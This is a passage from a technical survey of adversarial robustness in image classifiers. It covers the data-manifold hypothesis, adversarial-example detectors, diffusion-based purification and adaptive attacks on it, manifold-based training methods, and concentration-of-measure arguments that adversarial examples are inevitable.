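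The accounts also differ on whether adversarial examples should transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random starts have almost perpendicular frozen weights. In the linear example, a perturbation that shifts one model's score by 1 would typically shift the other's by about 0.02, so frozen weights cannot explain why real perturbations often fool separately trained networks. Normal weights learned from the data can explain this, because different networks would learn similar ones from similar images. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main remaining mystery for their model, and hope that the shape of the image manifold, which all networks share, will help explain it.

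## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Explanations based on normal directions assume that a typical attack moves an image away from the data manifold. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has observed the manifold of natural photographs. The claim also needs a minimum distance that counts as "off" the manifold, because almost any change to an image moves it at least slightly away.

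### The need for a tolerance

If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly on a 26-dimensional surface, almost any random perturbation, however small, would move an image off it, and the part normal to the surface would typically have 99.6% of the perturbation's total length. Yet random noise of the same size as an attack rarely changes the predicted label, so leaving the manifold cannot be enough to cause a misclassification.

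A testable claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold has to compare their distance from it with that of clean data. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that clean data lie within a distance $\alpha$ of the manifold and adversarial data at least $\gamma$ away, with $\gamma>\alpha$. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generation, instead defines off-manifold points as those whose probability density is below a chosen threshold.

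Whether an adversarial example counts as off the manifold can depend on the chosen distance threshold. Camera noise with a standard deviation of two colour steps moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43. A threshold that counts such a photograph as on the manifold also includes adversarial examples perturbed by the same distance, which is close to the common budget of 0.5.

Every test also needs a substitute for the manifold, such as artificial data with a known generating rule, the outputs of a trained image generator, or distances to nearby training images. Some substitutes are very rough. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) try to keep attacks near the manifold so that they transfer better between networks. The version that needs the least computation resizes the image or reduces its number of colour levels.

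### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared ordinary pixel attacks with attacks that change only the inputs of an image generator. The generator attacks stay on the surface formed by the images the generator can produce. They used synthetic images, whose manifold they knew, and the standard data sets EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (celebrity faces), whose manifolds they approximated with trained generators.

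Ordinary adversarial examples left the data manifold, but others lay on it. Those on the manifold behaved like the mistakes a network makes on new, unaltered images, and training on them improved accuracy on new images. Experiments on concentric spheres, where the manifold is known exactly, also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

A small example shows why on-manifold adversarial examples and test errors occur together. Suppose all data lie on the line $z=0$, the true class is the sign of $x$, and a classifier uses the sign of $x-0.1+20z$. It misclassifies every input between 0 and 0.1. An attacker can move an input from 0.12 to 0.08, which changes the classifier's answer but not the true class. Correcting the threshold from 0.1 to 0 removes both the test errors and the on-manifold adversarial examples. The weight of 20 on $z$ remains, so an attacker can still change the classifier's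 answer for an input at $x=1$ by moving it just over 0.05 off the line.

Some adversarial examples therefore lie on the data manifold, but the evidence still supports the narrower claim that ordinary pixel attacks move images off it. Shamir and colleagues' results fit this claim, since they found that attacks confined to an approximation of the manifold succeed but need perturbations several times as long as those of unconfined attacks. Off-manifold directions matter most for explaining why a network with very few test errors can still be fooled by small changes to nearly any image.

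*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) found a similar benefit from on-manifold training in a network that detects AI-generated images. The attack altered the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, then ran the full generation process. Training on the resulting images raised the detector's generalisation score from 79.19 to 94.63, more than training on pixel attacks did. The manifold in this study consists of one generator's outputs, so the result is little evidence of where photographs lie.

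### Removing the off-manifold directions

An MNIST experiment in *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) suggests that normal directions do not fully explain adversarial vulnerability. Bell and colleagues projected the digits onto 28 main directions, so that the data lay on a known flat surface, and trained a network with a penalty that pushes its gradient to lie along that surface. The gradients became more aligned with the surface, but accuracy under attack rose only slightly, and by less than with adversarial training. Bell and colleagues do not consider the network robust to projected gradient descent.

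Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, start from similar failures of dimension reduction. They call directions in which the data vary a lot "on-manifold" and directions in which they vary little "off-manifold", so the data themselves extend slightly off the manifold. In their example, a classifier separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak, a low-variance feature, separates the rest.

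Gradient descent learns to use the beak slowly. The step size must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which is the high-variance one. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues show that the number of steps needed in a low-variance direction grows with

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2},$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations in the high-variance and low-variance directions. If the first is 100 times the second, training takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Meanwhile, the loss quickly falls to a level set by the overlap in wing length. When the overlap is small, this level is low and training appears to have finished.

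Haldar and colleagues argue that the unfinished boundary leaves too small a margin. Suppose wing length $a$ is spread evenly from −0.2 to 1 for birds and from −1 to 0.2 for insects, and a beak coordinate $b$ is 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. The boundary $a+3b=0$ classifies every animal correctly but comes within about 0.03 of some of them. The boundary with the largest margin, $b=0$, is 0.1 from all of them.

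However, the average distance to the unfinished boundary is 0.22, so most animals are farther from it than from the ideal one. In this example, slow convergence makes only the ambiguous cases more fragile, while real networks are fragile around almost every image. The example also conflicts with the account of Tanay and Griffin, who attribute fragility to boundaries that depend too much on low-variance directions, because the ideal boundary here depends only on those directions.

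The proposed remedy is second-order optimisation, which takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flatter. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs, using the optimiser Adam with and without KFAC, an approximate second-order method. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks kept rising for much longer, and faster with KFAC. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the KFAC networks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Adam alone for 4,000 epochs reached about 60% at a budget of 8/255. Robustness did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers.

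The CIFAR-10 figure would be remarkable if it held up, since ordinary training normally gives about 0%. But projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss is a weak test of a network trained this long. The network's scores can keep growing while its decision boundary stays in place, and at a score margin of roughly 100 the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack stalls. AutoAttack's score-difference attack avoids much of this problem and would better test whether the distance to the boundary grew.

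The theory also suggests why adversarial training works. Perturbed images vary more in the low-variance directions, which speeds up convergence there. With $\sigma_\parallel=1$ and $\sigma_\perp=0.01$, perturbations that add a spread of 0.1 reduce the factor of 10,000 to about 100.

### Stability under random noise

Bell and colleagues also compared what surrounds natural and adversarial images. For a classifier $C$, they call an input $x$ $(\gamma,\sigma)$-stable if

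$$\Pr\big[C(x')=C(x)\big]\ge\gamma,\qquad x'\sim N(x,\sigma^2 I),$$

that is, if at least a share $\gamma$ of noisy copies keep the label that $C$ gives to $x$, whether or not that label is correct. The $\gamma$-persistence of $x$ is the largest noise level below which $x$ is always stable in this sense. They estimated it by sampling, with $\gamma=0.7$. For two classes and a flat boundary at distance $D$, the 0.7-persistence is $1.91D$.

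The table gives some of their averages. The ImageNet rows are for pictures of goldfinches and adversarial versions of them.

| Data and network | Test accuracy | Persistence, natural images | Persistence, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, weak regularisation | 92.09% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, one layer, strong regularisation | 86.89% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 97.61% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
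| MNIST, convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36% | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | not reported | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | not reported | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the convolutional networks, adversarial images lose their label under much less noise than natural ones, but in the one-layer networks they tolerate more noise than natural ones. Fooling the one-layer networks took such large perturbations that the altered images ended up deep inside the wrong class.

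Part of the difference could arise because many attacks stop just past the boundary, where persistence is low. Bell and colleagues therefore followed the straight path from a goldfinch to an adversarial image. Persistence dropped sharply at the boundary, which they take as a sign that the boundary curves around the adversarial class. Even very slight curvature can have this effect in high dimensions. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 100 in 3,072 dimensions. An input 0.5 inside the ball has a persistence of 0.16, compared with 0.95 if the boundary were flat, because noise moves it a long way sideways and out of the ball. Noise almost never changes the label of an input 0.5 outside the ball, since sideways movement takes it farther away.

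Persistence therefore describes the shape of the decision boundary rather than an image's distance from the data manifold. The noise used to measure it moves both natural and adversarial images off any low-dimensional surface. Low persistence is compatible with adversarial images lying off the manifold, but it would also occur if they lay on it, in a narrow region of the wrong class.

### Adversarial images from a diffusion model

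A diffusion model can generate adversarial images from scratch instead of perturbing a photograph. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) aim to imitate natural adversarial samples, unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. They attribute many of these errors to classifiers relying on misleading context, such as the ocean around a shark. Their method steers the diffusion model towards images that combine the true class with features of a wrong one, while also following a classifier's gradient.

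The table shows results for attacks developed against the network ResNet-50. The last column shows how much the images differ, as a group, from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers mislabel. Lower values mean greater similarity. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model to edit existing photographs.

| Images | Errors of ResNet-50 | Average errors of eight other networks | Distance from ImageNet-A |
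|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 94.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 76.8 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 95.9 |

The pixel attack hardly transfers, while NatADiff's images fool most of the other networks more than half the time. NatADiff's images also caused error rates of 55% to 67% in two adversarially trained networks. This fits the distinction between the two failures, because networks trained on similar photographs can share mistakes about natural-looking images, and training against small pixel changes does little to correct those mistakes.

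The evidence that the images resemble natural errors is weaker. The version that transfers best is no closer to ImageNet-A than unaltered photographs. The version with a random wrong class is closer, but so is DiffAttack. Collins and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's low value to the photographs it starts from, although those photographs themselves have a value of 94.7.

Some of the apparent errors may also be defensible answers, because the text prompt for the combined image names both classes. If it names a burger and a banana, for example, the image may show both, and "banana" would be a reasonable label. A diffusion model also does not guarantee that its images lie on the manifold. Collins and colleagues point out that simply adding a classifier's gradient to the generation process tends to produce images with an ordinary, barely visible adversarial perturbation.

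### Detection as a test

If adversarial inputs were reliably off the manifold, a detector that measures distance from the data should catch them, even when the attacker knows how it works. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed a detector based on a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension, computed from a network's hidden layers. Moving a point off a surface makes its distances to nearby data more equal, which raises the estimate. For example, a point with neighbours at distances 1 and 2 has an estimate of $1/\log 2\approx1.4$. Lifting the point by 5 at right angles to the surface changes the distances to 5.10 and 5.39 and raises the estimate to 18.

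Local intrinsic dimensionality distinguished adversarial examples made by several standard attacks from clean inputs. However, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that the method's success varied with how confidently the network misclassified the adversarial examples, and that it was ineffective against examples made for a different network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten other detectors and concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

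Recent papers still report high detection rates against standard attacks. *GradID* (2025) uses the intrinsic dimension of gradients and detects more than 92% of adversarial images for each of five attacks on CIFAR-10. It sets its thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so rejecting everything outside that range would also reject about a fifth of clean images.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues extended such methods to vision-language models, which convert images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and place matching pairs close together. Clean embeddings vary mainly in a few directions. For one version of the model CLIP, adversarial embeddings had more of their length in directions where clean embeddings vary little, and reconstructing them from ten main directions was less accurate than for clean embeddings. This is direct evidence of movement away from the clean data,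 but only in embedding space. The movement is also unsurprising because the attacks targeted the embeddings.

Under their theory, adversarial embeddings should also be farther, on average, from randomly chosen clean embeddings. Being off the surface does not by itself imply this. For example, if clean data are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, a point at one end is on average 5 away from a random clean point, while a point one unit above the middle is off the line but only about 2.8 away on average.

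They then tested attacks designed to both mislead the model and lower the detector's score. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) before and after the attacks were adapted to the detector in this way. An AUC of 100 means perfect separation of clean and adversarial inputs, and 50 means chance. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs.

| Model and detection score | Flickr30k, standard | Flickr30k, adaptive | COCO, standard | COCO, adaptive |
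|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), neighbour distance | 99.99 | 67.82 | 99.97 | 74.47 |
| CLIP (convolutional), local dimension | 98.45 | 83.81 | 99.54 | 93.14 |
| CLIP (transformer), neighbour distance | 100 | 61.16 | 100 | 68.44 |
| CLIP (transformer), local dimension | 99.37 | 31.56 | 99.98 | 83.82 |
| ALBEF, neighbour distance | 99.75 | 51.38 | 98.54 | 71.53 |
| ALBEF, local dimension | 94.99 | 71.78 | 91.80 | 89.86 |

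Several of the adaptive results are near chance, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the detectors as robust. A value of 31.56 means that adversarial inputs usually look more normal than clean ones. Some standard attacks were also hard to detect. Neighbour distance gave only 54.84 on Flickr30k when the attack targeted ALBEF's combined representation of image and text. For the same attack, adaptation raised the local-dimension result from 74.26 to 89.83, so an attacker would have done better with the standard version, and the adaptive attacks were not the strongest possible.

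An input that evades a detector could still be off the manifold, because the attacker may only have found a weakness in the detector's score. But these detection failures undermine the claim that adversarial inputs are off the manifold by an amount that current methods can reliably measure.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect such failures. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, meaning that it accepts a clean image, labels it correctly, and rejects every misclassified input within $\epsilon$ of it. It can then be used to build a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting anything. Given an image altered by at most $\epsilon/2$, the new classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.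 The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any accepted input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it lets us compare detection claims with robust accuracy. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which suggests that the detectors had not been tested against strong enough attacks.

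## Defences and training methods based on the data manifold

Adversarial purification moves every input towards the data manifold before an ordinary classifier labels it. Unlike a detector, it does not have to decide whether an input has left the manifold. If attacks mostly push images perpendicular to the manifold, purification should undo them whatever method the attacker used, and the classifier needs no retraining.

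### Purification with generative models

Early purifiers relied on image generators. Defense-GAN (2018) replaced an input with the closest image that a generative adversarial network could produce. PixelDefend (2018) adjusted the input's pixels to make it more probable under a model that generates images one pixel at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that such defences usually did worse than adversarial training, especially against attackers who knew the defence. The usual explanation was that the generators were not good enough.

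Their own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. It first mixes the input $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon .$$

The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each, and the classifier labels the result. The initial noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without destroying the object in the picture. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which gives $\alpha\approx0.90$. At this setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 colour steps relative to the image, while the attack changes each value by at most 8.

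Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but not how close they get. For a single image, a typical perturbation at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.08, which is 6.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The distributions of noisy copies of the clean and perturbed images therefore overlap by less than 0.2%, so the denoising has to remove most of the perturbation's effect. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but this bound is never smaller than the original perturbation, so it gives no reason to expect purification to bring the image closer to the clean one.

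### Better attacks on diffusion purification

A strong attack needs the gradient of the whole defence, but storing every denoising step takes too much memory. Many tests used a shortcut called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works badly for diffusion purifiers because they change even clean images considerably. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation.

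Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that the adjoint method, which depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver, had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was. They computed gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, which fits in memory, and averaged them over 20 random draws of the noise. A later purification paper, *ADBM* (2024), also described the earlier tests as insufficient and developed its own attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, did the same independently. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

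| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Projected gradient descent, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Projected gradient descent, shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Its own adaptive attack | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei | Projected gradient descent, noise known | 23.7% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | White-box attack, noise known | 16.8% |

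Real attackers would not normally know the noise, so the last two rows understate the protection against a single attempt. But attackers can often try again. If an altered image has a 30% chance of fooling one random purification, an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing each image once ignores this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, tested several purifications of each image and corrected errors in earlier gradient code. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

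A majority vote over many purified copies restored some robustness against norm-bounded attacks. Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote too, reducing accuracy to about 0% with smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. They limited these perturbations by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so this result is not comparable with results for a norm budget of 8/255.

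Other defences lost at least as much accuracy with Lee and Kim's gradients. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which uses a different kind of generator, fell from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim also retested SODEF, the classifier with stable equilibria, on top of a network trained with TRADES. The apparent gain from adding stable dynamics had come from poor gradients, since SODEF's AutoAttack accuracy dropped from 57.76% to 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the TRADES network alone.

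### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei found that purification moved altered images farther from their clean originals. The ℓ2 distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. As a group, the purified images became more like clean images, but the size of this improvement did not reliably predict robustness.

The increase in distance comes from the purifier's randomness. When the noise was held fixed and only the input varied, purification shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 around an image to a radius of 0.24. Purification thus moves nearby inputs to the same new region and brings them closer together.

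A simple model shows where the squeezing comes from. Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in direction $i$, and each denoising step moves the image a distance proportional to $h$ towards more probable images. One step multiplies a perturbation in direction $i$ by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

With $h=0.005$, one step leaves 99.5% of a perturbation along a data-surface direction with variance 1, and 50% of a perturbation along a normal direction with variance 0.01. After three steps, 98.5% and 12.5% remain. Purification therefore removes mainly the normal part, as the manifold account requires.

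With 100 noise steps, DiffPure shrinks random perturbations to 23% of their length, so an attack of 8/255 should affect the classifier roughly like one of 1.8/255. Liu and Wei used the undefended classifier's sensitivity to predict 27.8% accuracy at that size, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version without the initial noise, they predicted 45.3% and measured 34.9%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that an attacker can choose directions that shrink less than average. Using 150 noise steps raised DiffPure's accuracy with known noise to 35.3%, still less than half of what the best adversarially trained networks achieve.

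Kassis and colleagues object to projection because it assumes that the denoiser works correctly on adversarial inputs, even though the denoiser is also a neural network. They prove that an attack on the whole system steers the purifier towards producing images that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes this as a change in the denoiser's weights, although only the input changes, and it does not establish how far an attacker can steer the output within a given budget. Their measurements are stronger evidence. They show that purification protects against normal perturbations, but that an undefended classifier is too fragile for this protection to suffice.

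### Purifiers that optimise the image

Newer purifiers adjust the input repeatedly to make it more probable under a diffusion model. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the current image at two or three noise levels. High noise suppresses more of the perturbation, and low noise preserves more detail. With two levels and denoised images $u_{\text{high}}$ and $u_{\text{low}}$, each step moves the image towards

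$$u_{\text{high}}+\gamma\,(u_{\text{low}}-u_{\text{high}}).$$

Setting $\gamma=1.5$, which exaggerates the detail that high noise removes, gave the best results against ℓ∞ attacks. The table compares two attacks on CIFAR-10, both of which average over the purifier's randomness. The first approximates the gradient through the purifier, and the second computes it through the full process. Score-Opt and AAOpt are earlier purifiers of this kind.

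| Purifier | Projected gradient descent, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full process |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO with a perturbation model | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO loses 17 points under the second attack, so the approximate gradient had missed many adversarial examples. However, the second attack is not always stronger, since Score-Opt does nine points better against it than against the first. The AutoAttack figures also come from 128 images, so plain TARO's figure is uncertain by about eight points either way.

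The 87.50% accuracy would exceed the best RobustBench result by 12 points, even though the classifier has no robustness of its own. The version that achieved it includes a model trained on adversarial perturbations, so it no longer depends on the image manifold alone. Wesego and Rooshenas also report 90.10% accuracy for this version on 64 images against DiffBreak's smooth perturbations. These results call for caution because DiffPure's accuracy fell by more than 20 points within a year when other researchers wrote better attacks.

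### Voronoi cells instead of balls

Another approach changes the region in which adversarial training looks for misleading inputs. Balls around the training images cover almost none of the tube around a high-codimension manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, replace each ball with the image's Voronoi cell, the set of all inputs closer to that training image than to any other:

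$$\mathrm{Vor}(x)=\{x' : \|x-x'\|\le\|z-x'\| \text{ for every other training image } z\}.$$

For evenly spaced training points on a straight line, each cell is a slab that extends infinitely in the directions perpendicular to the line. Together the slabs fill the whole tube, whereas touching balls covered 2.3% of it in 3,072 dimensions. The cells also remove the need to choose a budget, because a cell is smaller where another class is near.

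Training starts at an image and follows the gradient of the loss until the next step would leave the cell. To save time, the procedure checks only the ten nearest training images from each of the other classes. It ignores images of the same class because crossing into their cells does no harm.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell scored networks by their average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. On artificial data made of two parallel planes, Voronoi training scored 0.99 at codimension 10 and ordinary adversarial training scored 0.94. At codimension 500, the scores were 0.92 and 0.87. Voronoi training's advantage was 0.05 in both cases, even though the coverage of the balls is far worse at the higher codimension.

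On MNIST, the Voronoi network kept 76.3% accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained for perturbations of only 0.3. Retraining that network for 0.4 raised its average score from 0.67 to 0.76, against 0.81 for the Voronoi network, so most of the difference came from the training budget. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi network had lower clean accuracy. This may be because differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart, which let the search for adversarial examples go more than three times as far as the usual budget. The tests used only the gradient-sign attack and a basic iterative version of it, and there is no AutoAttack result to compare with current defences.

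### Training on the manifold

On-manifold adversarial training searches among the outputs of an image generator $G$. If $z$ is the generator's input for a training image, the network trains on

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\,G(z+\zeta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that training on images generated on the data manifold improves accuracy on new, unaltered images. It does not necessarily help against pixel attacks, because in the earlier linear example it would leave the weights normal to the data subspace unchanged.

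### Adversarial training with generated images

The simplest use of generative models, generating extra training data, is also the most successful. A diffusion model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images produces millions of new labelled ones, and a network then trains adversarially on both. The new images sample the data surface more densely. Because the network still trains on pixel perturbations around each image, this method also constrains the directions normal to the surface, which on-manifold training does not.

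*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial training on images from better generators produces more robust classifiers. With 50 million generated images, the largest CIFAR-10 network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous record. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 8.03 points.

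*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Earlier record holders had divided their computation inefficiently among these, and a better division raised the record robust accuracy to 73.71%. MeanSparse (2024) takes a network trained in this way and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages. It currently leads RobustBench at 75.28%.

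The fitted curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, so getting much further by scaling alone would take an extremely large amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the attacks produce pictures that no longer look like their original class. A classifier that scored perfectly by always returning the original label would therefore sometimes disagree with what people see. The best network is still about 15 points below the estimated human level. The human study was small, however, and the 90% for networks is an extrapolation.

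This ceiling is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart. An altered image can be ambiguous even if it doesn't match any altered image from another class, especially at 32 × 32 pixels.

The gains from generated images are weak evidence for the manifold account. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove an upper bound on the share of the tube covered by balls around the training images, and this bound grows only in proportion to the number of images. Going from 50,000 to 50 million images multiplies it by a thousand, which in the earlier example with a 20-dimensional surface would raise the covered share from about $10^{-33}$ to $10^{-30}$. Because the balls still cover almost none of the tube, the extra images must help by teaching the network patterns that carry over to places between the images.

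More data would help for that reason even if photographs had no manifold structure, as in Prach and Lampert's example with randomly labelled combinations. But the generator learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier and still improves the classifier, so it seems to capture regularities of natural images that adversarial training alone does not learn. A test of the geometric explanation would have to vary codimension while keeping the amount and quality of the data fixed.

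### Shaping hidden representations

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, try to control geometry inside the network. Their method trains one layer at a time and freezes each before starting the next. The loss for a layer is

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|+\beta\,L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $d_F$ is the mean squared distance between the layer's outputs for images of different classes, $d_B$ is the same for images of one class, and $\alpha$ is a target slightly above 1. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a temporary classifier with fixed random weights. After the last hidden layer, a final classifier learns from its outputs.

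In many dimensions, classes can be well separated even at a ratio of 1.1. For example, if two classes have equal variance in each of 1,000 hidden neurons, their centres at that ratio are 14 standard deviations apart along the line that connects them. A modest target therefore allows variation within each class while keeping the classes easy to separate.

The main networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and were trained on MNIST and on a greyscale, 28 × 28 version of CIFAR-10. They were about as accurate on clean images as networks trained in the usual way, but lost accuracy more slowly under Gaussian noise and the gradient-sign attack. Classifiers applied to the deeper layers were the most robust to both.

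Ren and colleagues connect this with how the variance of a layer's outputs is spread over its principal directions. If the variance declines steeply from one direction to the next, a few directions dominate and the representation is smooth. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found steeper declines in deeper layers of networks trained on MNIST. Under random noise, accuracy increased with steepness. Under gradient-sign perturbations the relationship was not monotonic, so smoothness by this measure does not reliably predict robustness to deliberate changes. Jiang and colleagues perturbed each layer's own input, which is different from attacking the image.

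These tests do not establish robustness to strong attacks. A single gradient-sign step is a much weaker attack than projected gradient descent. The hidden neurons use tanh, whose slope is almost zero for large inputs, which can make the gradients too small to guide an attack. Small greyscale images are also an easier test than the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark.

Another weakness is that the loss does not penalize a large weight on a direction in which the data never vary, because it depends only on distances between the outputs for training images. An attacker can use such a weight to push an input across the gap between two well-separated classes.

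## High dimension and the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable

Several theorems show that if inputs have many dimensions and are spread out widely enough, every classifier has adversarial examples close to most inputs, whatever its architecture or training. These results challenge the idea that a better classifier could get rid of adversarial examples, which underlies training methods and defences based on the data manifold. The proofs use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, and their relevance to photographs depends on whether photographs are spread out in the way the proofs require.

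### Concentration of measure

The squares of the coordinates of any point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a single coordinate of a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. On an ordinary globe this is 0.58, and random points fall at all latitudes. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, and 95% of the surface lies within about 0.035 of the equator. The same is true of any other equator, since any direction can be chosen as north.

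Almost every point is therefore close to both hemispheres. If we enlarge the southern hemisphere to include all points within 0.1 of it, the enlarged region covers 55% of the surface on a globe, but in 3,072 dimensions it leaves out less than two parts in 100 million. The isoperimetric inequality extends this to irregular shapes, because any region that covers at least half the sphere will, once enlarged by the same distance, cover at least as much as the enlarged hemisphere.

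The concentration function describes this effect for any space with a distance and a probability distribution $\mu$:

$$\alpha(\epsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\epsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}.$$

Here $A_\epsilon$ contains all points within $\epsilon$ of the set $A$. The function gives the maximum probability that a random point lies more than $\epsilon$ from $A$, over all sets $A$ with probability at least 1/2. For the unit sphere it is at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$. For the uniform distribution on the cube $[0,1]^n$, which contains all possible images with $n$ values, it is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ in the ℓ2 norm. The second bound does not depend on $n$, but distances in the cube grow with $n$. Two random points in 3,072 dimensions are typically 22.6 apart, yet all but about four points in a million are within distance 2 of any given half of the cube.

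### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Let $f$ be a classifier, $c$ the function that gives every input its correct label, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered one. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack:

- Changed prediction: $f(x')\ne f(x)$. The classifier gives the two inputs different labels.
- Error region: $f(x')\ne c(x')$. The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
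- Corrupted instance: $f(x')\ne c(x)$. The classifier does not give the altered input the original's correct label.

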